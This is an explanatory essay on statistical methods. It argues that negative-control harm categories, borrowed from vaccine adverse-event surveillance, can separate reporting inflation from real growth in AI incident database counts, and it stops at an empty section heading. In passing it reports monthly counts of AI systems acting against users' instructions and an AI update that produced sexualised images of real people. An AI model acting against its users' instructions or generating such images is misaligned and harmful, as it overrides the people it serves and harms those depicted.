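# Using negative-control harm categories to estimate reporting inflation in AI incident databases

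## What a rise in reported AI incidents can mean

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article, that the editors of one such database, the AI Incident Database, gather news coverage and combine articles about the same event into one entry. An incident is one event and a report is one article or submission about it, so a much-discussed incident can have many reports.

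The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index. Such figures are hard to use as a measure of how much harm AI does, especially just after a widely covered failure. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the story runs for weeks. Over the next three months, twice as many chatbot incidents enter the database as in the three months before. Someone then asks an analyst whether AI has become more harmful.

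The count may have doubled because the chatbots do more harm each time people use them, because more people use them, or simply because journalists and the public now look out for this kind of event and write it up when they find it. Vaccine safety researchers have the same problem when a new vaccine is in the news. Some of them use negative controls, which are health events that the vaccine cannot plausibly cause. If those events also appear more often in the reports, something other than the vaccine is raising the numbers.

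### Monitoring that waits for reports

Incident databases resemble what health agencies call passive surveillance, a form of safety monitoring in which an agency collects the reports people send in instead of looking for cases itself. The standard example is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies have run since 1990. Anyone can file a report, including patients, doctors and manufacturers. *Post-Marketing Surveillance of Human Rabies Diploid Cell Vaccine (Imovax)* explains that VAERS staff accept every report without judging whether a vaccine caused the event. This openness helps the agencies learn of unexpected problems early, but it also means that the number of reports depends on how many people decide to file one.

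Ignoring this can lead to large errors. Cormack (2022), in *The Absurdity of Death Estimates*, examined claims that VAERS data show vast numbers of deaths from COVID vaccines. The claims relied on multiplying reports by an "underreporting factor", a supposedly fixed ratio of actual events to reported ones. Cormack objects that the ratio is not fixed. VAERS users must acknowledge a disclaimer before accessing the data that report numbers alone cannot show how frequent a problem is.

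Reading a 55% rise in reported AI incidents as a 55% rise in harm requires a similar assumption, that the share of harms reaching the database stays the same from one period to the next. The analyst does not need to know what that share is. If one harm in a hundred reaches the database in both years, entries grow at the same rate as harms, so under-reporting alone does not prevent the analyst from measuring a trend. But if the share rises to two in a hundred, entries double even when the number of harms stays the same.

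### Three factors in one count

The possible explanations fit into one equation:

**expected entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

Exposure is how much people use a product, and so how many chances there are for harm. It is measured in units that suit the product, such as conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car. Harm per unit of exposure is how often one of those chances turns into harm. Reporting probability is the chance that a harm that occurs is recorded in the database.

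*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and warns that raw incident counts from any source combine them.

The following figures, all invented, show the effect for a chatbot over one month.

| Situation | Conversations (millions) | Harms per million conversations | Harms that occur | Reporting probability | Expected entries |
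|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 20 | 20 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Harm per conversation doubles | 10 | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Reporting probability doubles | 10 | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot distinguish the three doublings. When use doubles, harms rise from 200 to 400, although each conversation is as safe as before. When harm per conversation doubles, harms also rise to 400, but because the product has become more dangerous. The last row shows reporting inflation, a rise in entries that comes from a higher reporting probability with no rise in harm. Vaccine researchers have a related term, "stimulated reporting". *Serious and Non-serious Hepatitis Reports* lists it, along with media coverage and the growing number of vaccinations, among the possible reasons the pattern of VAERS reports has shifted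 since 2020.

The question "has AI become more harmful?" can refer to total harm or to harm per use, and an analyst should settle which one the questioner means. Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use. A correction for reporting can at best recover the change in total harm, so the analyst also needs figures on use to find out whether each use has become more dangerous.

In practice several factors will move at once. It is then easier to work with growth ratios, where each ratio is the value after the failure divided by the value before it:

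**growth in entries = growth in exposure × growth in harm per unit × growth in reporting probability**

If use grows by 25%, harm per use by 25% and reporting probability by 28%, the number of entries doubles (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.28 = 2), although no single factor has grown by even a third. The equations give the expected number of entries, and actual counts vary around it by chance. If the expected number is 20 a month and incidents happen independently, any count from about 12 to 29 is unremarkable, so a small change in a small category may be due to chance alone.

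### How publicity raises the reporting probability

Before a harm becomes a database entry, somebody must notice it and connect it with an AI system, a journalist must write about it, and somebody must submit the article. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of those reach the database. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose journalists cover 20% of harms and people submit half of the resulting stories, so the reporting probability is 10%. If coverage rises to 30% and submission to two thirds after a scandal, the reporting probability doubles to 20%, although neither rate has doubled.

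Whether more reporting could plausibly double the number of entries depends on the share of harms that already reach the database. If half do, reporting could at most double the entries, because the share cannot exceed 100%. If only one in a thousand does, the increase could be much larger. Atherton describes all the reporting worldwide as "a fraction" of the AI harms that people experience. Nobody knows how small that fraction is, but it clearly leaves room for reporting inflation.

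The probability that an incident is recorded can also fall. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) studied the articles in the AI Incident Database in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* and found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. Reports rose strongly in 2023, along with attention to ChatGPT, which had come out the previous November. Booth's figure of 50% annual growth in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 therefore starts from a year of weak collection and may overstate the growth. How much is uncertain because the counts for past years keep changing as new entries come in, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

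### What the published increases leave open

Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. His account is valuable because an editor sees the material come in, but he did not say how much of the rise this explains. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the same increase, from 233 to 362, to the presence of AI systems in more real-world settings. The two explanations can both be true, but neither comes with a number that an analyst could use to subtract its effect.

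The increase from 233 to 362 entries is a growth ratio of 1.55, and its interpretation depends heavily on the missing numbers. If, purely for illustration, AI use grew by 30% and harm per use stayed constant, reporting probability must have grown by about 20%. If use doubled instead, the product of harm per use and reporting probability must have fallen by about 22%. The published increase is therefore compatible with AI having become safer per use.

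Booth describes how Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues used a language model to sort the incidents by type. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, while reports of incidents arising from people's interaction with AI, including chatbot-related delusions, rose. General growth in media interest cannot explain this on its own, because an equal increase in reporting for all harms would have raised every category by the same proportion if nothing else had changed. Either the harms themselves changed, or journalists shifted their attention from one subject to another, which would raise the reporting probability for some harms and lower it for others.

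Monthly figures raise the same difficulty more sharply. The Loss of Control Observatory, a government-funded British project, collects posts on the social network X in which users describe AI systems acting against their instructions. It counted 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the increase under a headline about growing risks. But the Observatory pointed out that its statistics depend on how widespread AI tools are (exposure) and how willing users are to speak openly about problems (reporting probability), as InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reported.

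The jump is far too large to be chance, and it is hard to believe that use of the tools nearly doubled in a month. The remaining explanations are that the systems behaved differently, that people became more willing to post, or both. The Observatory also found that the share of cases with more serious consequences had grown. This is weak evidence against a pure reporting effect. Publicity that only encouraged people to post minor complaints would have reduced that share, but news about serious cases may prompt users with serious cases of their own to come forward.

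Sometimes one event clearly increases both harm and attention. In late December 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed users to sexualise images of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and the British media regulator opened an investigation. AI News reported that the monthly count in a second collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, peaked at 435 in January 2026. The scandal and the peak may be connected, although the timing does not prove it. Even if they are, an analyst could not dismiss the peak as an artefact of publicity, since the harm was real and large, or treat all of it as new harm, since journalists are likely to pick up AI stories during such a scandal that they would otherwise have passed over.

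### A harm that the failure cannot have changed

The analyst needs a measure of the growth in reporting probability that does not depend on the harm in question. Negative controls may supply one. For example, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) studied the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. Their 93 negative controls included "contusion of toe", a bruised toe. A flu vaccine does not bruise toes, so if bruised toes seem more common after vaccination, the excess must come from chance or from a fault in the data or the comparison. The same fault may also affect the results for events that the vaccine could cause.

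Schuemie and colleagues worked with electronic health records, where the main worry is that vaccinated people differ from the people or periods they are compared with. In passive surveillance, negative controls can also detect a greater readiness to report. Turfah, Wen and Zhao (2023), in *Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines*, used 36 negative controls on VAERS data because they were concerned that heightened awareness made people more likely to report an event after a COVID vaccine than after another vaccine.

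For AI incidents, the equivalent of the bruised toe would be a category of harm that the publicised failure cannot have made more or less frequent. Suppose the failure concerns a chatbot's medical advice, and the analyst finds a suitable category unrelated to chatbots. If entries in that category rise by half in the following months while the real harm holds steady, the rise indicates how much reporting has grown. The analyst can then check whether entries about chatbot advice have risen by more than half.

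No one appears to have published such a calculation for an AI incident database, so it is unknown whether the method carries over from vaccines. That depends on whether it can separate the reporting factor from the other two, and on what assumptions it needs to do so. Anatomy guarantees that a vaccine does not affect toes, but for AI harms the analyst has to argue for each category that the true amount of harm stayed steady, even while use of many AI products is growing. A category with steady harm will still mislead if the headlines made journalists more interested in chatbot stories than in any others.

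## How negative controls are used on vaccine reports

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment does not cause, directly or indirectly, but that is open to the same bias as the event under study. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out this definition in *Epidemiology* in 2010, and Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit them with popularizing the term in the field. Lipsitch and colleagues took the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. If the result still appears, something else must have produced it.

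A bruised toe clearly meets the first condition for a flu vaccine, but whether it meets the second depends on the bias. Suppose vaccinated people see their doctors more often, so doctors record more of their minor ailments. A bruised toe is a reasonable control for this bias because a patient might mention it during a visit but would hardly make an appointment for it. A broken hip is a poor control because it brings people to hospital however rarely they see a doctor. It would be about equally common in the records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the comparison was fair.

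The 2010 definition addressed confounding, in which a third factor influences both who gets the treatment and who falls ill. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) extended the definition to two biases that are closer to over-reporting than confounding is. Selection bias comes from who or what enters the data, and measurement bias comes from errors in what people record, remember or choose to say.

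One of their examples is a study of birth defects and contaminated drinking water that used a media campaign to recruit families who had lived in the area. Families with both a sick child and contaminated water might have been especially keen to respond, which would have made the water look more dangerous than it was. To check for this bias, the researchers looked at contamination during the last three months of pregnancy, which is too late to cause the defects. They found no association, which made the bias less likely. The control here was a harmless period of exposure instead of an unrelated illness, but the reasoning is the same.

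In another example, a trial of safer water storage and chlorination in Bangladesh, parents in the treated households reported 36% less diarrhoea among their children. They may have done so only to please the researchers. The researchers therefore also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which clean drinking water could not plausibly prevent, and found no reduction in either.

This result supports the finding on diarrhoea, but Arnold and colleagues note that the controls could have missed one kind of bias. Parents who understood that clean water should prevent diarrhoea and not earache might have under-reported diarrhoea alone. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a failed check is always a cause for concern, but a passed check does not prove there is no bias. A later methods paper, *Negative controls*, adds that a control can also look normal because two opposing biases offset each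 other.

Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, rank health events by how easily knowledge of the treatment can affect whether anyone records them. Death from any cause is the least susceptible, and major strokes and serious fractures are close to it. Skin rash is near the other end, and complaints that only the patient can perceive, such as headache and fatigue, are the most susceptible. To help find a control that shares the bias, Núñez and Matthews recommend choosing one from the same level as the event under study. The ranking is based on their judgement, not on measurements, but it gives an analyst a reason to be suspicious when the two events are far apart.

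### How established the practice is

Negative controls are common in research on health records. The handbook of OHDSI, an international network of researchers who use such records, lists them in its *Method Validity* chapter among the checks that apply to every method of estimating a treatment's effect. But Bots and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that general guidance on choosing controls and reporting the results was still lacking.

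Analysts can use negative controls to detect a bias or to correct for it. A control can reveal a bias if the bias moves it in the same direction as the event under study. To subtract or divide out the bias, an analyst needs a control that the bias affects by the same amount as the event, or must know how the two amounts relate. Some researchers instead use the spread of results across many controls to adjust their significance tests, a technique called empirical calibration.

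Negative controls are much less common with passive reports. The US Food and Drug Administration explains in *Data Mining at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research* that it looks for vaccine problems in VAERS by disproportionality analysis, which compares how often reports about different products mention an event. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also runs VAERS, says in *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that when scientists find an unusual pattern, they may study it in other systems to learn whether the risk is real. It is unclear whether either agency also routinely compares its VAERS results with negative controls. The published examples appear to be a few research papers, two of which are detailed enough to show how the method performs.

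### The reporting odds ratio

VAERS cannot show how often an event occurs, so analysts compare reports with other reports. A common measure, the reporting odds ratio, is the odds that a report about one product mentions an event, divided by the same odds for reports about other products.

For example, *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counted the VAERS reports that mentioned hearing or balance problems from the last quarter of 2020, when the first COVID vaccine became available in the United States, to the end of 2025.

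| Reports about | Hearing or balance problem | No such problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| COVID vaccines | 24,974 (*a*) | 1,007,277 (*b*) |
| Flu vaccines | 347 (*c*) | 39,314 (*d*) |

The reporting odds ratio is (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*). The odds are 0.0248 for COVID vaccines and 0.0088 for flu vaccines, so the ratio is 2.8. If hearing problems made up the same share of both sets of reports, the ratio would be 1.

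*Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products* sets out the ratio and its usual 95% confidence interval, exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]. In this example, the interval runs from 2.5 to 3.1. Almost all of its width comes from the smallest count, the 347 flu reports. The interval covers only chance variation, so a very precise ratio can still be badly biased.

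Suppose that publicity makes people *k* times as likely to report any problem after a COVID vaccine. Then *a* becomes *ka* and *b* becomes *kb*, so the ratio is (*ka*/*kb*) / (*c*/*d*), and the *k* cancels. The following table applies this to the figures above, leaving the flu reports unchanged. Only the first row uses real figures.

| Change in reports about COVID vaccines | Hearing reports | Other reports | Reporting odds ratio |
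|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (actual figures) | 24,974 | 1,007,277 | 2.8 |
| All reports double | 49,948 | 2,014,554 | 2.8 |
| Only hearing reports double | 49,948 | 1,007,277 | 5.6 |
| Only other reports double | 24,974 | 2,014,554 | 1.4 |

In general, publicity multiplies the ratio by the factor by which reporting of the event grows, divided by the factor by which reporting of everything else grows. The ratio therefore changes when the mix of reports changes, but not when all reporting grows by the same factor.

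This is an advantage for someone who only wants to know whether a vaccine has an unusual pattern of side effects. For example, *COVID-19 Vaccine-Associated Transient Global Amnesia* used the ratio because people were expected to over-report problems after COVID vaccines. The ratio corrects for over-reporting if it affects all side effects equally, but it doesn't show how much reporting has grown. If every category in an AI incident database doubled after a scandal, each category's share of the entries would stay the same. An analyst who wants to estimate reporting inflation therefore has to use the counts themselves.

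Publicity is often uneven, and the ratio does not correct for uneven publicity. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes notoriety bias, in which media attention or an official warning about one drug and one side effect increases reports of that combination. The effect can spread to similar drugs. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown also increased for other drugs in its class.

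The last row of the table corresponds to what Cutroneo and colleagues call masking. A large number of reports about well-known reactions, such as fever, lowers the ratio for every other event and can hide a real problem.

Checking the result with several formulas does not correct for uneven reporting, because such formulas all start from the same four counts. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* treats an event as a signal only if four different measures agree. This helps against false alarms from small numbers, which some of the measures allow for, but uneven reporting still affects every measure.

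Negative controls add information that the four counts do not contain. An analyst can calculate the reporting odds ratio for the event and for a control, and divide the first by the second. When both events are rare, the total number of reports nearly cancels out, and the result is close to

**(event reports ÷ control reports for the new vaccine) / (event reports ÷ control reports for the old vaccine)**

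Suppose, using invented numbers, that reports about a new vaccine include 600 cases of dizziness and 300 bruised toes, while reports about an old vaccine include 20 of each. The ratio of dizziness to bruised toes is 2 for the new vaccine and 1 for the old one, so the result is 2 / 1 = 2. A wave of extra fever reports would lower the odds ratios for both dizziness and bruised toes but leave this comparison almost unchanged. The remaining assumption is that publicity affects the reporting of dizziness and bruised toes equally.

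### Thirty-six controls in VAERS

Turfah and colleagues applied this idea to VAERS reports about adults from September 2016 to December 2022, comparing COVID vaccines with flu vaccines. They had 687,236 reports about the mRNA vaccines, made by Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, and 50,065 about flu vaccines. They calculated reporting odds ratios for 1,089 events, adjusted for age and sex.

Turfah and colleagues used 36 controls. Each appeared in at least 300 reports, and the most common appeared in about 16,300. They reasoned that the ratios for the controls should centre on 1 if there were no reporting bias, and that over-reporting after COVID vaccines would push them higher.

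The arithmetic above shows that over-reporting raises the controls above 1 only if it is uneven. This would happen, for instance, if people reported sore arms about as readily as after a flu vaccine but also reported unrelated ailments they would normally have ignored. It would also happen if each report about a COVID vaccine listed more complaints, since that would raise the odds for every event. If people had filed three times as many reports of every kind, the controls would have stayed at 1.

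Turfah and colleagues then compare each event with the 36 controls. Their statistical model produces about 3,000 sets of plausible ratios, and the differences between the sets reflect the uncertainty in the data. An event passes in a set if its ratio is higher than that of every control. They call the event a signal if it passes in more than 90% of the sets.

Seventeen events met this standard for the mRNA vaccines. The table shows some of them, with ratios converted from the paper's logarithms.

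| Event | Reporting odds ratio | Probability of exceeding all controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular menstruation | 32 | 1.00 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 17 | 1.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | 1.00 |
| Loss of smell | 13 | 1.00 |
| Delayed menstruation | 9 | 0.91 |
| Thrombosis | 7 | 0.91 |
| Death | 7 | 0.94 |

The controls greatly changed what counted as a signal. Without them, an analyst might take any ratio clearly above 1 as a warning. Death had a ratio of about 7, with a narrow margin of error, yet in 6% of the sets it did not exceed all the controls. In those sets, at least one control must have had a ratio of roughly that size, although no vaccine is known to cause that event. A ratio of 3 or 4 could easily result from the way people reported events.

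The standard is also very strict, because the control with the highest ratio sets it. One unsuitable control with a high ratio would raise the standard for all 1,089 events, and adding more controls can raise it but never lower it. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is not among the seventeen, although it is one of the best-known side effects of the mRNA vaccines and earlier work with VAERS had already detected it. It did pass when Turfah and colleagues used a simpler model that estimates each event separately.

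For the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, nine events passed, including several kinds of blood clot. The nine did not include Guillain-Barré syndrome or a rare clot in the brain, two problems that VAERS had helped to reveal for this vaccine. Turfah and colleagues excluded events with three or fewer flu vaccine reports, which may have removed the rare clot. Guillain-Barré syndrome also appears in flu vaccine reports, which would keep its ratio low.

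Some of the events that passed probably had a cause other than the vaccine. Turfah and colleagues note that death, loss of smell and taste, and low blood oxygen may reflect COVID infections around the time of vaccination. The highest ratio for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was for "vaccine breakthrough infection", which means that a vaccinated person caught COVID. The controls could not remove this effect because an epidemic makes loss of smell more common but not the unrelated ailments used as controls.

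Turfah and colleagues also tested their model on 250 artificial datasets for each of three settings and found that it estimated the ratios better than simpler models did. These datasets included no over-reporting, so the tests do not show how well the controls remove it. The list of seventeen signals is the best evidence on that, and it is mixed. Many of the events match findings from other studies, but some are probably effects of infection, and the list omits a confirmed side effect.

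### Skin complaints as a check on hearing complaints

Wu and colleagues used a design closer to what an AI incident analyst would need, because it compares reports before and after an event. They asked whether complaints about hearing had increased after the first COVID vaccine because the vaccines affected hearing or because people had become more willing to report. They analyzed 1,347,820 VAERS reports from 2018 to 2025, covering all vaccines. To check for general willingness to report, they used rashes and dermatitis, which they call a "reporting-propensity sentinel".

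Wu and colleagues compared the eleven quarters before the authorisation with the twenty quarters from the start of 2021. The second period is almost twice as long, so growth per quarter is more informative than growth in the totals. The totals for all reports are approximate.

| Reports | 11 quarters before | 20 quarters after | Growth in total | Growth per quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin | 15,642 | 83,176 | 5.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
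| All | about 124,000 | about 1.2 million | 9.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Hearing | 1,155 | 26,331 | 22.8-fold | 12.5-fold |

Despite these figures, Wu and colleagues state that the absolute number of skin reports was "unchanged" when the vaccines arrived, and take this as evidence against a general increase in reporting. They base the statement on a rate ratio of 1.09. But their model includes an offset for the total number of reports, so it estimates changes in a category relative to that total. If all reports rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and skin reports from 100 to 500, such a model gives a ratio of 1, although there are five times as many skin reports.

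The ratio of 1.09 therefore concerns the share of reports that mention skin problems. A general increase in reporting would not change that share, just as it does not change a reporting odds ratio. Wu and colleagues cite this result as evidence against a general increase, but a general increase would produce the same result. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 2.39, so the share could have halved or doubled.

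The sizes of the jumps in the paper are also in doubt. Wu and colleagues fitted one trend line to the quarters before the authorisation and another to the quarters after it, and they give the immediate increase in hearing complaints as 2,317 per 100,000 reports. But their published coefficients reproduce the average rates in both periods only if this number is the gap between the two lines at the start of the time scale, just before 2018. In the quarter of the authorisation, the gap is about 883, which is still substantial but less than half the published figure. The models based on counts may have the same fault, which is another reason to rely on the plain counts in the table.

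Skin reports per quarter nearly tripled between those counts. The increase is compatible with a greater readiness to report but does not prove it, because people in the United States received hundreds of millions of doses of COVID vaccine in this period. The factor of 2.9 therefore combines a large growth in exposure with any growth in the probability of reporting.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that COVID vaccines can cause rashes, and cite estimates that 3% to 5% of recipients have some skin reaction. Skin complaints therefore fail the first condition for a negative control. Wu and colleagues reply that real reactions would have increased skin reporting, whereas the share of skin reports fell. This defends the use of the share, but the number of skin reports increased, and real reactions may account for part of that increase.

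If a treatment also causes some of the control complaints, the correction is too large and hides part of any real harm. Hearing reports grew 4.3 times as much as skin reports (22.8 / 5.3). If skin complaints were a valid control, this would be the increase in hearing complaints that general reporting and the number of vaccinations could not explain. But suppose, purely for illustration, that the vaccines caused half of the later skin complaints. Without those complaints, skin reports would have grown only 2.7-fold, and the unexplained increase in hearing complaints would be 8.6-fold.

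Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. Núñez and Matthews rank complaints like tinnitus, a ringing in the ears that usually only the patient can hear, as the most susceptible, one level above skin rash. Wu and colleagues say that hearing problems after COVID vaccination had caused considerable public concern. If this concern led people to report tinnitus but not rashes, part of the 4.3 reflects publicity.

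The mix of people in the data also changed. Wu and colleagues suggest that parents are less likely to notice hearing symptoms in a child than adults are to notice their own. If so, a campaign that vaccinated many more adults would increase hearing reports relative to skin reports, even if neither the vaccines nor the publicity had any effect.

Before the COVID vaccines, about 0.96% of VAERS reports mentioned hearing problems in an average quarter. Afterwards, the share was 2.42% for COVID vaccines, 0.88% for flu vaccines and 0.84% for other non-COVID vaccines. Wu and colleagues report a sudden 2.2-fold jump in hearing complaints about non-COVID vaccines, but these shares show no lasting rise. A general new interest in hearing problems therefore cannot explain the excess in reports about COVID vaccines.

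Either a real effect on hearing or news stories linking tinnitus to COVID vaccines in particular would produce this pattern. Such stories would prompt people with ringing ears to report a COVID vaccine but not a flu vaccine. Comparing tinnitus with skin complaints cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the stories would give nobody a reason to report a rash. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the increase as a reason to study individual patients, not as proof that the vaccines damage hearing.

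## Preparing the counts from AI incident databases

To apply negative controls to AI incidents, an analyst needs the number of entries in each harm category before and after the failure. These counts take more work to obtain than the VAERS counts because editors or software decide what counts as an incident and which articles describe the same one. If those decisions change between the two periods, the counts change too.

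### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some run keyword alerts and searches. Editors review each submission and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. The database's stated criteria are "adaptive", with a set of rules that grows over time, so editors may accept an event today that they would once have rejected.

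The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD uses software for nearly all of this work. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day and label each one an incident (harm has occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly follow) or unrelated. They also label the individual articles, and the most common article label replaces the event's original label if the two differ. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new event, and a language model decides whether to merge it with any of them.

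The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), works more like the first. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to both and found similar procedures. Anyone can submit an incident, and someone reviews it before publication. But AIAAIC has a wider scope, with one entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions.

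The sizes in the table come from Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, the listing of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and Agarwal and Nene. Agarwal and Nene's count for AIAAIC is more than two years old.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident number 1618 (end of July 2026) | About 18,579 incidents and hazards (22 October 2026) | 905 incidents (5 May 2024) |
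| Who or what selects entries | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| Date of the event | Usually a full date | Full date | Year only |
| Access to the data | Weekly snapshots | Downloads of up to 100 results | Google Sheet |

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that AIAAIC records only the year. This makes it little use for comparing a few months before a failure with a few months after. The OECD monitor has by far the most entries. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

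The OECD's large number of entries is useful for studying short periods, but many entries are hazards rather than events in which anyone was harmed. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards among 14,530 entries. In September 2026, the hazards listed included a warning by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic that AI could soon take over the internet. Such warnings are likely to become more common after a scandal even if nothing else has gone wrong, so an analyst should count only incidents.

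The analyst will usually have to sort the entries into harm categories. AIAAIC reserves its harm data for paying members. In the AI Incident Database, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had been classified under its main harm taxonomy when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A language model can do the sorting, but the AI Incident Database found that its own tool's severity ratings sometimes differed widely from people's, and it advises treating the resulting trends as illustrative. Whether a person or a model sorts the entries, the same written rules should apply to both periods, and the dates should preferably be hidden.

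### How one harm becomes an entry

Suppose that a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, receives wrong advice and collapses. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that such a harm must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice the harm. A collapse is obvious, but a mild reaction might not be.
2. **Attribution.** The man or his doctor has to connect the collapse with the chatbot, not just with the medicines.
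3. **Recording.** Someone has to make a record that survives, such as a saved conversation or a hospital note.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who will report it. The family might call a journalist or sue the company.
5. **Capture.** A contributor has to submit the article, or the OECD's software has to find it.
6. **Scope.** The case has to meet the database's definition of an incident.

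Publicity probably acts most strongly on attribution, disclosure and capture. If another chatbot's medical advice has been in the news for weeks, the doctor is more likely to ask about chatbots, the journalist to want the story, and contributors to be watching for it. Publicity makes little difference to whether anyone notices a collapse, though it may help people recognise subtler harms. A 12% rise in the chance of passing each of the six stages would almost double the reporting probability (1.12⁶ = 1.97).

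Eager contributors can increase the number of entries in the AI Incident Database, but they don't affect the OECD's software, which uses only what news outlets publish.

Publicity can also discourage disclosure. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies are reluctant to document harms because claimants could use the records in court. After a scandal that leads to lawsuits, an analyst might therefore see fewer incidents disclosed by companies and more from court filings.

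### Counting incidents instead of reports

More articles about the same harm do not mean more harm, so the basic unit should be the incident. The number of reports is also a poor measure of attention. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports in total and between 1 and 58 each. They found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told them that he or she stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much time one person had.

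Incidents also vary in scale. One entry from 2026 covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, while another covers a single delivery robot that hit a bus shelter. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide whether repeated failures of the same system are one incident or many. They also note that journalists sometimes merge separate cases into one larger story that lacks the details database editors need to list them individually. If this happens more often once a subject is popular, the incident count will rise less than the reporting. An analyst can limit the problem by regrouping the entries from both periods under one fixed rule, such as one incident per victim or per court case.

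### Choosing the date of an entry

An entry can have three dates, which can be years apart: when the harm occurred, when the first article about it appeared, and when someone submitted it to the database. Atherton lists the 148 incidents that the editors of the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, along with their dates of occurrence. Of the first 122, only 41 occurred in those three months, while 78 were older and 3 had no date. Several dates fall on the first day of a month or year, which may mean that the editors did not know the exact day.

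The choice of date can greatly change the result. In an invented example, 200 harms occur in the three months before a scandal and another 200 in the three months after it. The probability that a new harm is reported doubles from 10% to 20%. After the scandal, journalists also uncover 10 of the earlier harms.

| Method | Entries before | Entries after | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By date of occurrence | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
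| By date of first article | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |
| By date of first article, recent harms only | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |

Dating incidents by occurrence puts the rediscovered harms in the earlier period, which hides part of the reporting inflation. Dating them by the first article puts these harms in the later period, which makes the chance of reporting a new harm appear to have grown more than it did. The estimate in the last row is correct because it excludes the rediscovered harms.

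A reasonable rule is to date each incident by its first article and count it only if that article appeared within, say, 30 days of the event. This excludes harms that surface slowly, such as those that become public through a lawsuit, so analysts studying them will need a longer limit. The submission date is the least suitable date to use, because it mainly reflects when contributors and editors did their work.

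### Dating the failure and setting the periods

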